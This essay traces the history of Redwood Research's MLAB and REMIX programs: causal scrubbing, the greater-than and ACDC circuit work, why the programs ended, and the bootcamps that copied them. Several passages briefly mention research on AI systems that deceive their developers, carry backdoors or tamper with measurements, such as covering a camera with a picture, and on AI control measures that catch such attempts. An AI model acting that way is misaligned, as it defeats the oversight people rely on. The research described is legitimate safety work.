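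The score of 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The scrubbed loss was 1.22, while a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of balance, the share of balanced strings in the test data, would have had a loss of only 0.573. The score is high because the random baseline is very high, at about 4.4 if one works backward from the other figures. The network is extremely confident, so shuffling the labels makes its loss very large. Redwood's researchers pointed out the comparison with a constant guess themselves, but still thought the explanation quite meaningful, given how heavily the loss penalizes confident mistakes.

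For the language model, the researchers used web text in which induction was likely to help. The simple account was the one with "Harriet Vane": a first-layer head marks each token with its predecessor, and the induction head finds the match. It recovered barely a third of the performance. They then made three changes:

- The induction head could compare runs of three tokens instead of single ones.
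- Its queries and values could also use what the first layer had computed at the current token.
- They treated three first-layer heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, as if each attended only to the current token itself.

The revised account is more accurate but less simple. Part of the improvement came from letting information through more routes, which reduces what the test can scramble. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters would permit no swaps, so it would score 100% without explaining anything. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how much the hypothesis rules out.

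### Why a good score proves little

A low score shows that something is wrong with a hypothesis, at least for the data in the test. But a wrong hypothesis can also score high, partly because the test can't separate features that always occur together. If the first number in the data were always 1, 3, 6 or 8, the numbers above 3 would be exactly the even ones. A researcher could then mistake a detector of even numbers for a detector of numbers above 3, and the swaps would never reveal the mistake.

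Errors can also cancel out, because the test compares average losses. If scrubbing raises the loss on one example from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers it on another from 0.6 to 0.2, the average stays at 0.4 and the hypothesis gets a perfect score, even though the network's behavior changed on both examples. Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and colleagues discussed such failures in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. A reader suggested comparing the losses example by example, which would catch this case, but thought that opposing effects within a single example could still cancel.

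Components that suppress a behavior cause a related problem. The indirect object circuit includes "negative name movers", heads that make the model less likely to choose the correct name. If a researcher leaves them out of the hypothesis, causal scrubbing replaces their activations with irrelevant ones, which weakens this effect. The resulting improvement in performance can hide a drop caused by something else the researcher missed.

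Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a feature, so it is awkward to use for features that vary continuously. The data may also contain no matching input for a long text. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

*Causal Scrubbing* proposes handling false positives with an adversary, who would try to make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changed the score most. The adversary could expose the omission of an important mechanism by adding it. But REMIX was going to rely on the basic test, without an adversary. Redwood planned to require this test for all serious research that participants submitted for internal review, while letting them explore with any technique. Redwood knew that the test could only reject hypotheses, but still expected the requirement to make reviewing much more efficient.

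### Redwood's reasons and Shlegeris's doubts

Redwood hoped that many parallel projects would show whether its findings about GPT-2 small applied to other behaviors and other models. Each project might also turn up something unexpected, as the work on indirect objects had. In the long run, Redwood hoped interpretability could distinguish between two AI systems that behave identically throughout training, one for the right reasons and the other to deceive its developers. Researchers would have to examine the systems' internals, because testing their behavior on the training data can't tell them apart.

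Redwood had other reasons to run REMIX even if the research disappointed. It might hire participants who did good work, and the rest would take useful skills elsewhere. It also thought that someone might eventually need to run a huge collaborative alignment project, and it wanted practice. In the announcement, Redwood said it might assign staff to improve the software during the program and build a shared wiki for observations about parts of models.

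Shlegeris weighed these reasons in the same announcement. He estimated that the research alone would justify the money and probably the organizers' time. But he thought there were strong reasons to doubt that estimate, since it is unusual for a large group to make progress this way. The decision to go ahead therefore depended partly on the value of training people and getting experience with large projects.

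His main worry was how much the research could reveal about models in general. Redwood had picked behaviors such as indirect object identification because it expected them to be easy to interpret. Shlegeris called this "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where the light is best. He suspected that models rarely use a simple algorithm and mostly rely on huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb, as they seemed to in Redwood's study of "is" and "was". In that case, even a perfect explanation of how a model completes the "Bob and Alice" sentence would reveal little about most of what the model does.

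The objection is about how far the results generalize and leaves open whether the individual explanations are correct. Shlegeris still thought the work was worthwhile. He was still learning from new examples, though he found it plausible that this would slow down after about ten more projects. REMIX alone could have reached that point, since 40 participants in groups of four would make ten projects. So the case for running it at that size depended heavily on training and practice, or on some groups finding something new.

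### The greater-than circuit

One of the groups produced a widely cited paper, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). It studied sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. A footnote credits REMIX for the work of Michael Hanna, then at the University of Amsterdam, and Ollie Liu, then at the University of Southern California. Variengien, one of the researchers behind the indirect object circuit, worked on the paper during an internship.

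They scored the model by adding up the probabilities it gave to valid end years and subtracting those it gave to invalid ones. Scores could range from −100%, with all the probability on invalid years, to 100%, with all of it on valid years. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the parts responsible. This method replaces the values passed along one chosen route through a network and leaves the other routes unchanged. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A part that normally favors years above 32 would then favor years above 01, so the score would drop if the part was important.

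The search led to the last four MLPs and several attention heads in the middle and later layers. The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year and copy them to the end of the sentence. Two of the MLPs then raise the probabilities of the years above that number. The final MLP mainly raises the probabilities of the first 50 years or so after the start year, which makes sense for wars and other events that rarely last longer.

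In the main test, only the routes in the circuit received information from the real sentence, and everything else received the 01 version. The model still scored 72.7%, which the researchers give as 89.5% of its original performance. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model now gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. Both results suggest that the circuit includes most of what the model uses for this task. The researchers also found related tasks that used the same circuit, so the model had done more than memorize one kind of sentence, though they didn't think it fully understood the mathematics.

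The 89.5% is not comparable with the causal scrubbing scores because it is based on probabilities instead of losses, and because the test checks only which routes matter. Causal scrubbing also checks what information each route carries, by swapping in activations that should mean the same thing. The streetlight objection also applies, since Hanna and colleagues deliberately designed a simple task that a small model could do.

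### Automating the search

A commenter on *Causal Scrubbing* looked forward to seeing whether REMIX could turn the method into a way of finding circuits as well as checking them, and how often well-meaning people would get false positives. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) partly automated the search for circuits with a program called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). They write that the work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX, and they thank Oliver Hayman for working on an earlier prototype during REMIX.

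ACDC needs a set of prompts that show the behavior and a matching set that don't, such as sentences about wars with start years of 32 and 01. It then works backward from the output:

1. Take a connection leading into the current part of the network, and replace the value it carries with the one from the matching prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. ACDC uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
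3. If the divergence has increased by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until every connection has had its turn. Those that remain are the proposed circuit.

With a threshold of 0.01, for example, ACDC would remove a connection if removing it raised the divergence from 0.030 to 0.034, but keep it if removing it raised the divergence to 0.090. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the behavior less accurately.

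On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already identified all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five types of component in the known circuit. But Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with earlier work is an imperfect standard, because the earlier circuits probably contained some unnecessary connections and missed some important ones.

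ACDC also tended to miss parts that work against the correct answer, including the negative name movers. Its results depended strongly on the threshold, the measure of performance and the choice of matching prompts, and it failed in some settings. Even when it works, it only produces a list of connections. A researcher still has to find out what the parts do, and can then test that explanation with a method like causal scrubbing.

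### Mentorship, hires and other results

The critics of spring 2023 viewed the program much less favorably. From conversations, they had the impression that many REMIX projects lacked adequate research mentorship and failed in predictable, avoidable ways. They also questioned whether it made sense to bring in so many people for a line of research that Redwood was about to leave. They wrote anonymously and didn't name the projects, so their claim is hard to check. The two papers don't contradict it, since a few groups can do very well while most struggle. People with experience in this kind of research also helped with both papers. Variengien and Conmy had worked on the indirect object circuit, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped develop causal scrubbing, co-authored the ACDC paper.

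Right after the month ended, one participant wrote that they had learned from it that life can sometimes be ten times better, and that it can really be that simple. This is high praise for the experience but not evidence about the research.

Hires are harder to attribute to REMIX because Barnes's count of her team's hires doesn't separate REMIX participants from MLAB alumni. Redwood had also hoped to hire from the program, but it was soon moving away from interpretability, which would have made participants' new skills less useful to it.

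Redwood later published its software along with teaching material from REMIX, but didn't push others to use the software. A contributor to the discussion of causal scrubbing advised anyone who wanted to apply the method to write their own software, because Redwood's was probably more trouble than it was worth.

### The methods in later research

Causal scrubbing never became the common standard that Redwood had wanted. Shlegeris suggested some reasons in a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*: the method is moderately annoying to implement, it makes researchers' explanations look bad, and people in the field don't focus much on whether their explanations are faithful. Redwood tried applying it to indirect object identification and got results he called mediocre. Another commenter largely agreed but pointed to successful uses on very small models, including a network trained on modular arithmetic,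 for which the existing explanation held up quite well.

*The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how language models process different languages, calls path patching the most standard and widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability and cites Hanna and colleagues among its sources. It says the technique's main advantage is this popularity, which lets researchers compare their results with earlier work.

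Researchers have also looked for faster alternatives to ACDC, which tests connections one by one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a paper titled "Attribution patching outperforms automated circuit discovery". Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many swaps at once, much as backpropagation avoids nudging every weight separately.

Readers of the causal scrubbing post noticed its similarity to work at Stanford by Atticus Geiger and others, who also tested explanations by swapping activations between inputs. Geiger (2025) brings causal scrubbing, path patching, circuit analysis and several newer techniques into a single mathematical theory. In this theory, an explanation is a simplified causal model of the network, and its faithfulness can be a matter of degree.

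Several people from this work later helped set the field's agenda by co-writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They include Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who had both worked on causal scrubbing, and Conmy and Stefan Heimersheim, from the ACDC paper. By then they were at FAR AI, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper about how to evaluate interpretability research, still cites the greater-than circuit.

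## Why Redwood ran neither program again

Redwood seems never to have announced the end of either program. When it advertised REMIX on the EA Forum on October 27, 2022, a reader asked that day whether there would be another MLAB soon or whether REMIX, which had a similar training week, was replacing it. Max Nadeau replied, "No concrete plans one way or the other." After the second course, Redwood wrote on an undated page of its website that it had no plans to run MLAB again, but that readers could request the curriculum and sign up for updates.

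Nadeau's reply is weak evidence that Redwood had decided against a third course. Redwood had waited more than three months after the first course before inviting applications for the second, so it was normal to have no plans eight weeks after the second ended. On the same schedule, a call for applications to a third course would have come around December 2022 or January 2023. By then Redwood was running REMIX, and its leaders were changing their minds about the research behind that program.

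Shlegeris, Nadeau and Thomas, who were best placed to explain why the programs stopped, do not seem to have done so publicly. Shlegeris and Greenblatt have talked at length about losing faith in interpretability, but apparently have not given that as the reason for ending either program. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from dates, budgets and later recollections, and MLAB and REMIX may have ended for different reasons.

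### Second thoughts about interpretability

Redwood had taken up interpretability in late 2021. Anthropic had shared some of its unpublished work on transformers, and Paul Christiano thought the direction was reasonable and suggested some first ideas. Shlegeris also thought it would suit him, because he considered himself unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts. In the conversation he and Greenblatt released in 2026, he says he most regrets this part of the decision, because the research turned out to need mainly a different skill.

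Causal scrubbing then let Redwood score explanations numerically. When the researchers applied it to previously proposed explanations, including the simple account of induction heads, the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris recalls that they had really believed some of these explanations were good, and that the results shook them a little. Greenblatt felt misled by the existing literature about how much researchers understood, though he says they may not have read it carefully enough.

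An explanation can be correct and still score low, because it may describe one mechanism and leave out many others. Such omissions were a serious problem for Redwood's long-term hope of telling an honest AI system from a deceptive one by its internals, because the deception could be in the unexplained part.

### The "is" versus "was" study

Greenblatt's study of how small models choose between "is" and "was" gave Redwood a second reason for doubt. Researchers usually picked behaviors that looked easy to explain. Greenblatt instead picked a behavior that accounted for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, and tried to explain as much of it as possible.

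His method was to rewrite the model's calculation as a sum. In a simplified version, the model's preference for "was" over "is" would be

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *b*₁₂ + *b*₁₃ + … + *c*₁₂₃ + …

Each *a* is the effect of one word by itself, each *b* is a correction for a pair of words, and each *c* is a correction for a group of three. In an invented example, "yesterday" adds 1.5 and "still" subtracts 0.5. The total of 1.0 would make "was" about 73% likely if there were only two options. If the pair also has a correction of −0.8, the total falls to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. An explanation that left out the pair correction would include the right words but put the probability at 73% instead of 55%.

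The number of terms grows quickly with their order. A 20-word passage has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five. Greenblatt recalls that the fifth-order terms were very hard to compute efficiently, and that the team wrote a lot of code to do it. He eventually got further with custom models whose arithmetic was easier to break into these terms. He also read a huge amount of web text to find out what each term was responding to.

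He saw no easy way to write down the many rules of thumb he found, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's choices without training another machine-learning model. That would give researchers a second network to explain without bringing them much closer to understanding the first.

Greenblatt also came to think that other researchers often fail to ask how much of a model's behavior a mechanism accounts for. They often alter one part of a network, see the behavior change as predicted, and conclude that they have found how the model does the task. Even if the experiment is sound, the mechanism may account for only a small share of the behavior.

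Redwood never published most of this work, so outsiders can't check it. The models were also tiny and sometimes unusual, and Greenblatt now thinks he made some poor choices and spent too long on infrastructure. His impression is that larger models are mostly no easier to explain, but he acknowledges the results may not fully transfer to them. Nadeau and colleagues had already mentioned the main finding in the REMIX announcement, so it isn't a product of hindsight.

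Shlegeris has a possible explanation for the mess. Proteins are a useful unit for understanding a cell because the parts of a protein are attached to each other, so they interact far more with each other than with anything else. He thinks nothing in a neural network's design produces similarly tightly connected groups. If he is right, any description simpler than the network's own arithmetic will lose a lot of information. Greenblatt, who is less categorical, thinks useful structure could still emerge during training and that biology is often harder to understand than the comparison suggests.

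### The break in December 2022

Shlegeris says an important part of his change of mind came during a week-long break in the middle of REMIX, in about December 2022. He remembers walking around alone in the classroom where he had been giving talks, asking himself whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and becoming more skeptical the longer he thought about it. But Greenblatt, who was away that week, says they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

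The October announcement partly supports Greenblatt. In it, Redwood included Shlegeris's worry that it was studying unusually easy behaviors, but also called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. An advertisement for a research program is likely to be optimistic, so Redwood's staff may have been less confident in private. Redwood most likely started REMIX with real doubts and lost much of its remaining confidence while the participants were there.

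Shlegeris and Greenblatt also tried to work out what the research would eventually be for. They looked for safety problems that nobody could solve without using a model's internals, then asked what the first project on each should be. That project often did not require the detailed, human-readable explanations that REMIX participants were trying to produce. Greenblatt sees later experiments at Anthropic as support for this view. Researchers there looked for problems that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, and he says they only needed to notice which individual features were active.

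*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, written by an outsider in 2023, similarly argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without it. It speculated that Redwood had stopped for this reason, based partly on a talk about alignment plans at an effective altruism conference that year. Because this guess came long before Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave their account, it is some evidence that they haven't reinterpreted their motives since.

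Shlegeris concludes that what Redwood should have done is "not do interpretability, basically", and instead spend the time thinking about how AI development would go and what a realistic safety plan would look like. Greenblatt finds this pretty reasonable but puts much of the blame on inexperience, since the team persisted with methods for too long and was slow to try rough versions first. If he is right, Redwood's disappointment came partly from its own mistakes and is weaker evidence about interpretability as a field.

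Neither of them thinks that everyone should stop. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a written debate about whether the field was on course to be useful. Greenblatt was somewhat skeptical but still considered it a reasonable bet for some resources, provided that researchers measured its usefulness and compared it with other methods. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but in July 2025 he told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it was one useful tool among many. Nanda kept working on it, however, so lower expectations don't by themselves explain why Redwood left.

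Redwood ran neither program again partly because it came to think its strengths were elsewhere. Shlegeris says he and Greenblatt are good at deciding what to do when an AI company is in a hurry and has few resources for safety. Ambitious interpretability gave them little chance to use that skill, because it aims for an understanding so complete that nobody has to compromise.

### Simple baselines, then AI control

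Redwood was still working on model internals in the first half of 2023. Its researchers looked for problems where seeing inside a network should give a clear advantage over studying only its inputs and outputs. They also became stricter about comparing every new method with the best simple one.

The comparisons often favored the simple method. In one project, the team tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, while the model was running. They started with complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, then found that simple baselines did better. Simple methods also worked best in another project, which produced a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, where an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving the intended result, such as by covering a security camera with a picture of an empty room. Greenblatt still thinks the benchmark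 had a good purpose, but finding suitable test cases took much longer than expected, and the models of the time were too weak for some of them.

The next change began in a meeting with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who suggested using the last 20 minutes to discuss what they would do if they had to align powerful AI systems right away. Shlegeris had given talks on this question for years, but this time the discussion went further. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, then about two months, and it became basically his full-time job.

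Greenblatt noticed that nearly all the promising methods they could clearly describe would stop an AI system from doing damage, or catch it trying, even if its goals were bad. Redwood developed this idea into AI control, the study of such methods. A developer can use them without first being able to explain how the network works.

An average of two or three people worked on the first control paper, which took about four months. Greenblatt thinks projects often go faster when very few people are responsible for everything. Redwood's most successful new research therefore needed far fewer people than the 30 to 50 it had invited to REMIX.

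After that paper, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered closing Redwood. They planned to get some attention for the paper, write a few blog posts, and then dissolve Redwood and join AI companies, where they could put control into practice themselves. Employees who asked about their job security were told they had none. Shlegeris and Greenblatt eventually decided against the plan for several reasons.

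An organization that might soon dissolve has little reason to plan a bootcamp or recruit a large group of new researchers. This helps explain why Redwood revived neither program around the end of 2023, but not why it issued no call for a third MLAB in early 2023, since the control paper did not exist yet.

The change in research priorities is a good explanation for why Redwood did not repeat REMIX. The program was meant to produce more interpretability research with Redwood's own tools. Redwood's anonymous critics wrote in March 2023 that it did not intend to pursue interpretability for more than another six months. By the following winter, when it could have run a second round, Redwood had stopped believing in that research and given it up.

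### Money, staff and the critics of 2023

The critics posted anonymously on the EA Forum at the end of March, saying that signing would have been professionally unwise. The group included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years of experience. They had sent Redwood a draft and made some corrections before publishing.

They complained mainly that Redwood had produced too little good research for its budget. They counted just over $21 million in funding, about two-thirds of it for Redwood itself and the rest for Constellation. They estimated that Redwood had about 3.5 times the annual funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley, without 3.5 times the output. They acknowledged that Redwood compared better per researcher, because the two groups had about the same number of researchers working on alignment.

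According to the critics, Redwood's research team had shrunk from a peak of 15 people, or 20 with interns, to 10. Around ten people had left, some in several rounds of layoffs. The critics blamed this partly on a lack of senior machine-learning researchers. The most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to a new PhD graduate's experience. They thought more experienced staff could have prevented at least two disruptive changes of direction, each of which had led to several people losing their jobs.

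They also criticized how Redwood treated its staff. They had heard of trial periods that lasted up to four months, frequent burnout, and dismissals with little warning. One former employee replied that they had expected an awesome experience but had an awful one, mainly for these reasons. Another person had learned from an automated email that a short contract had ended early, but later attributed this to a communication problem and remained optimistic about Redwood.

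On field-building, the critics were much kinder about MLAB than about REMIX. They thought many REMIX projects had lacked mentorship, and they saw the program as another case of expanding too soon. In a later comment, they estimated that as much as 25 to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone toward scaling up projects, including REMIX, before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in, though outsiders can only estimate such a figure roughly. They cited MLAB's relative success and good reviews as a reason to think that Redwood could also recruit senior engineers if it communicated better.

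Nate Thomas, still Redwood Research's chief executive, accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that Redwood's most important error had been to grow too quickly, and that this had contributed to some employees' bad experiences. Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him several times about the growth. He had worried that if Redwood waited for a very clear research plan, it would learn more slowly and give fewer people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. He most wanted Redwood to produce research faster, and he expected a smaller staff to get better management.

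Thomas also disagreed with parts of the critique. He said that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before its adversarial training project, and that causal scrubbing was its most significant work so far, well ahead of the indirect object circuit that the critics had praised. He wrote this months after the low scores had shaken Shlegeris's confidence. The two views are compatible, since exposing weak explanations can make a test valuable.

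Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, disputed the criticism that its first project had been bound to fail. He argued that people can say this about any ambitious project in hindsight, and that many of his own successes had looked unpromising to others. He thought Redwood's real mistake was taking months to notice that particular approaches weren't working. He also rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, which led some of the critics to revise their opinion. Another reader pointed out that the advice to hire more senior researchers was hard to follow because they were among the scarcest people in the field.

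The critics are anonymous, so many of their claims are hard to check, especially those based on private conversations. Thomas's reply is the strongest evidence on growth and staffing, because he agreed with the critics even though he had good reason to play the problem down.

### Why there was no third MLAB

The doubts about interpretability explain the end of MLAB much less well than the end of REMIX. MLAB taught general engineering skills that people working on AI control also need, such as building a transformer, computing gradients and training a model with rewards. If Redwood had objected only to the interpretability exercises, it could have cut them and kept the rest.

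Redwood Research's priorities did somewhat influence the course. In its call for the second course, Redwood promised skills relevant to the kinds of alignment research it considered most valuable, so when its opinion of that research changed, the curriculum would have needed at least some revision. But revising a few days of exercises is far less work than writing a new course, and needing to do so is not an obvious reason to stop.

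Redwood also does not seem to have regarded MLAB as a failure. Shlegeris calls it "a pretty good outcome" overall in the same conversation in which he says that Redwood should not have done interpretability. Participants had rated the second course very highly, so Redwood probably did not stop because it was disappointed with the teaching.

Redwood's shrinking staff better explains why it ran neither program again. Redwood had run MLAB partly to recruit, and it gained several employees through the first course. By early 2023 it was losing people, and by the end of March its chief executive thought it had grown too fast. Redwood no longer needed a large new group of potential employees, though the programs could still benefit other organizations.

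The organizers' time was also scarce. In the winter of 2022-23, Shlegeris was leading the work on causal scrubbing, giving talks at REMIX and reconsidering Redwood's whole research program. Another MLAB would have meant months of selecting applicants, updating exercises and recruiting teaching assistants. The summer participant who had praised MLAB's quality also said that this kind of outreach was valuable but "plausibly a distraction from the core mission". Thomas had argued in 2021 that an organization has to focus closely on alignment research to produce a lot of it. Redwood had run both programs anyway, but his argument was harder to set aside once its leaders agreed that they were producing too little research.

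The loss of expected funding may have contributed. The FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund, had promised Redwood $6.6 million, but FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the money never arrived. At the salaries of $150,000 to $250,000 that the critics gave for Redwood's less senior engineers, it would have paid for 26 to 44 years of one engineer's work. The timing fits, because FTX collapsed after the second MLAB and before a call for a third would likely have gone out.

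But Redwood still had Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant, and it ran REMIX after FTX collapsed, even though it paid the participants. Thomas didn't mention the lost grant when he explained his change of mind about growth. The loss probably made Redwood more careful, and it may have made funding for training programs harder to find in general, but there is no direct evidence that the loss stopped MLAB.

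Other programs may also have made MLAB less necessary. After the announcements of REMIX and causal scrubbing, the next programs Thomas advertised were the Visiting Researcher Program and the Astra Fellowship, which were at Constellation rather than Redwood. MATS, another program in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In London, the organizers of ARENA had started teaching a course that drew on MLAB's material.

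The Constellation programs came too late to explain why Redwood didn't call for a third MLAB around the start of 2023. Like MATS, they are research fellowships, which suit people who already have the basic skills, so they are closer replacements for REMIX than for a three-week engineering course like MLAB. ARENA was the closest replacement for MLAB, and once it was established, Redwood had less reason to start again. These alternatives help explain why the pause became permanent.

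Redwood probably never decided that MLAB was a bad idea. It seems to have put off deciding whether to run MLAB again while it ran REMIX, and when REMIX ended, Redwood had fewer staff, less money than it had expected and a new determination to concentrate on research. The turn to AI control research and the plan to dissolve Redwood then likely removed any remaining occasion for a third course. This account fits the dates and Thomas's comments, but one clear statement from an organizer would be enough to overturn it.

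### How newcomers have worked with Redwood since

Redwood has since taken on small numbers of newcomers and given them research to do. One such project was Redwood's follow-up to the first control paper, *Ctrl-Z*. *Ctrl-Z* extended the work to AI agents that take many actions in a row. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that some MATS fellows and several other people joined at various points. Aryan Bhatt led the project and was for some time the only person working on it full-time.

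The project took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the first control paper. Shlegeris mainly blames divided attention and doesn't suggest that the fellows slowed it down. Working on an unfinished project gives fellows research practice that MLAB's prepared exercises couldn't. But a project has room for only a few fellows at a time, and they must already be able to program and train models.

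Greenblatt has also helped people outside Redwood by publishing ideas for projects. One is to decode the reasoning AI systems do in lists of numbers instead of words. Another is to train a model on one or a few examples and observe how its behavior changes. Shlegeris is enthusiastic about similar experiments and thinks a curious person could quickly learn something interesting from them, because they require little engineering. He wishes Redwood had followed similar advice in 2022, when it asked newcomers to explain whole behaviors and pass a demanding test.

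By 2026, Redwood listed three main areas of work on its blog: AI control, evaluating and demonstrating strategic deception by AI, and advising governments and AI companies. It did not list a training program. People who wanted to work with its researchers could look for a mentor through a fellowship, but anyone who first needed to learn how to build a transformer had to do so elsewhere.

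## How the MLAB curriculum left Redwood and ARENA began, 2022-2023

When Redwood advertised the second MLAB in May 2022, readers asked for the course material, which was not public. After the course, Redwood offered access on request, so anyone who wanted to teach it elsewhere had to ask Redwood or know someone who already had the exercises.

Copies also spread outside Redwood. mtrazzi (2023) published a set of solutions in *mlab* between October and December 2023 and linked to a copy of the second course under another user's GitHub account, crsegerie. Redwood seems never to have announced a public release or a license for the exercises. Copyright normally reserves the right to adapt and republish code, so without a license, a stranger could study the exercises but would need Redwood's permission to build a public course on them. Several groups did build such courses, presumably with permission,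 but the terms are unclear.

### Shorter versions in five cities

The first imitation of MLAB began one day after the second MLAB did. An organizer at Aalto EA, an effective altruism group in Finland, had wanted to attend MLAB but couldn't for visa reasons, and decided to recreate its environment at home. The Finnish bootcamp ran from August 16 to 26, 2022, according to *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection Aalto EA Finland*. It copied the idea of learning together full-time, but it is unclear whether it used Redwood's exercises.

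In early 2023, other groups held bootcamps in Berkeley, Boston and Cambridge, England. The American program was called the Winter ML Bootcamp (WMLB). Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $284,629 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and for a student research program at Harvard and MIT. It is unclear how many people attended the bootcamps.

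These dates may help explain why Redwood held no third MLAB. Someone else organized a similar course in Redwood's own city at about the time Redwood might have run one, so Redwood may have felt less need to teach the material itself.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub ran the English course, called the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB), in January 2023 and again from March 26 to April 8. *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023) reports that 125 people applied for 20 places in January. The organizers planned to take 20 to 25 in the spring. The course was free, included accommodation and assumed no experience with machine learning, but participants had to spend 12 to 24 hours on exercises beforehand. The January group ranged from first-year undergraduates to experienced software engineers.

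The January participants were 93% likely, on average, to recommend the course. hannah also reports that 82% found it better than expected and 94% found it more valuable than what they would otherwise have done. These percentages match 14 and 16 people out of 17, so most of the group probably answered. The recommendation score is close to the 9.2 out of 10 for Redwood's second course. The Cambridge organizers had neither Redwood's staff nor the researchers at Constellation, so the similar score suggests that much of what participants liked came from the exercises and format. The organizers did have some MLAB alumni, including Rudolf Laine, who worked as a teaching assistant in January and described the job as a good way to revise the material.

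Teams of participants and teaching assistants from the January course also took first and second place in an interpretability hackathon that Apart Research, an AI safety organization, held that month. These results are a little more informative than a satisfaction survey because outsiders judged the work, but the teaching assistants were already experienced and a hackathon lasts only a few days.

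The Oxford version was smaller. Rio P announced it on the EA Forum as an iteration of MLAB for just under ten participants and two or three teaching assistants, from September 23 to October 7. The year was most likely 2023. Rio P wrote that WMLB had taken place "last year", which rules out 2022. In 2023 both dates fell on Saturdays, leaving ten weekdays for the ten days of lessons and a weekend for two optional days of preparation.

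### What a two-week course left out

Both courses in England compressed MLAB's three weeks into two. The table shows how many teaching days each had and includes ARENA's second course, from the summer of 2023, for comparison. ARENA's project time is its 30 weekdays minus the days spent on lessons.

| Subject | CaMLAB, spring 2023 | Oxford MLAB | ARENA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, image networks, backpropagation and training | 5 | 4 | 5 |
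| Building a transformer | 1 | 1 | 8, with interpretability |
| Interpreting transformers | 2 | 3 | included above |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Training on many machines | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Projects | 0 | 0 | about 6 |

The short courses kept the exercises from MLAB's first week almost whole. CaMLAB even spent a day on convolutions, the operation at the center of most image networks, and on `as_strided`, a PyTorch function that makes them efficient. A convolution slides a small filter along the data and calculates one number at each position. Take a row of five pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9 and the filter (1, 0, −1). The function presents the row as three overlapping windows without copying anything:

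- (0, 0, 0), which gives 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 0
- (0, 0, 9), which gives −9
- (0, 9, 9), which gives −9

The filter gives zero where the brightness is constant and a large number at the edge between dark and bright. Because the windows form an ordinary array, PyTorch can multiply all of them by the filter at once. The same method works in two dimensions for a photograph.

The cut material came from later in the course. Neither syllabus lists BERT, so participants built one transformer, a GPT, in a day or less. They probably missed little, since both networks use the same attention calculation. Neither course taught participants to divide training among several chips, which is a bigger loss for someone who wants to work on large models at an AI company. Training on several chips is also the hardest part for a small host to provide. Rio P marked only three of the Oxford exercises as better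 with a graphics chip, and participants could do most of the others on an ordinary processor.

The short courses also had no equivalent of MLAB's optional project week. But they kept a good deal of interpretability, which took two of the ten days in Cambridge and three in Oxford. One of the Oxford days covered networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

### The first ARENA

ARENA grew out of the same material but became longer than MLAB. Callum McDougall founded it, according to his forum profile, *Callum McDougall*. In *How ARENA course material gets made* (McDougall, 2024), he mentions learning about the indirect object circuit from a talk given during the second MLAB. This suggests that he was there, though it is unclear whether he was a participant or a teaching assistant. He taught the circuit at the Boston winter bootcamp in early 2023.

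The earliest trace of ARENA is from October 2022, about a month after the second MLAB ended. Cody Rushing's *ARENA-work* records exercises from the "2022 Virtual ARENA program", dated October to December. This was probably ARENA's first course, or the online part of it, because the organizers later counted the May 2023 course as their second. How many others took part, and whether any of them met in person, is uncertain.

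Rushing's record starts with MLAB exercises. In the first weeks, he wrote convolutional networks, built a 34-layer ResNet and tried to recreate GPT-2, but by November 8 he had only a "rather broken" version. Someone following an online course probably had less help with such problems than MLAB participants did.

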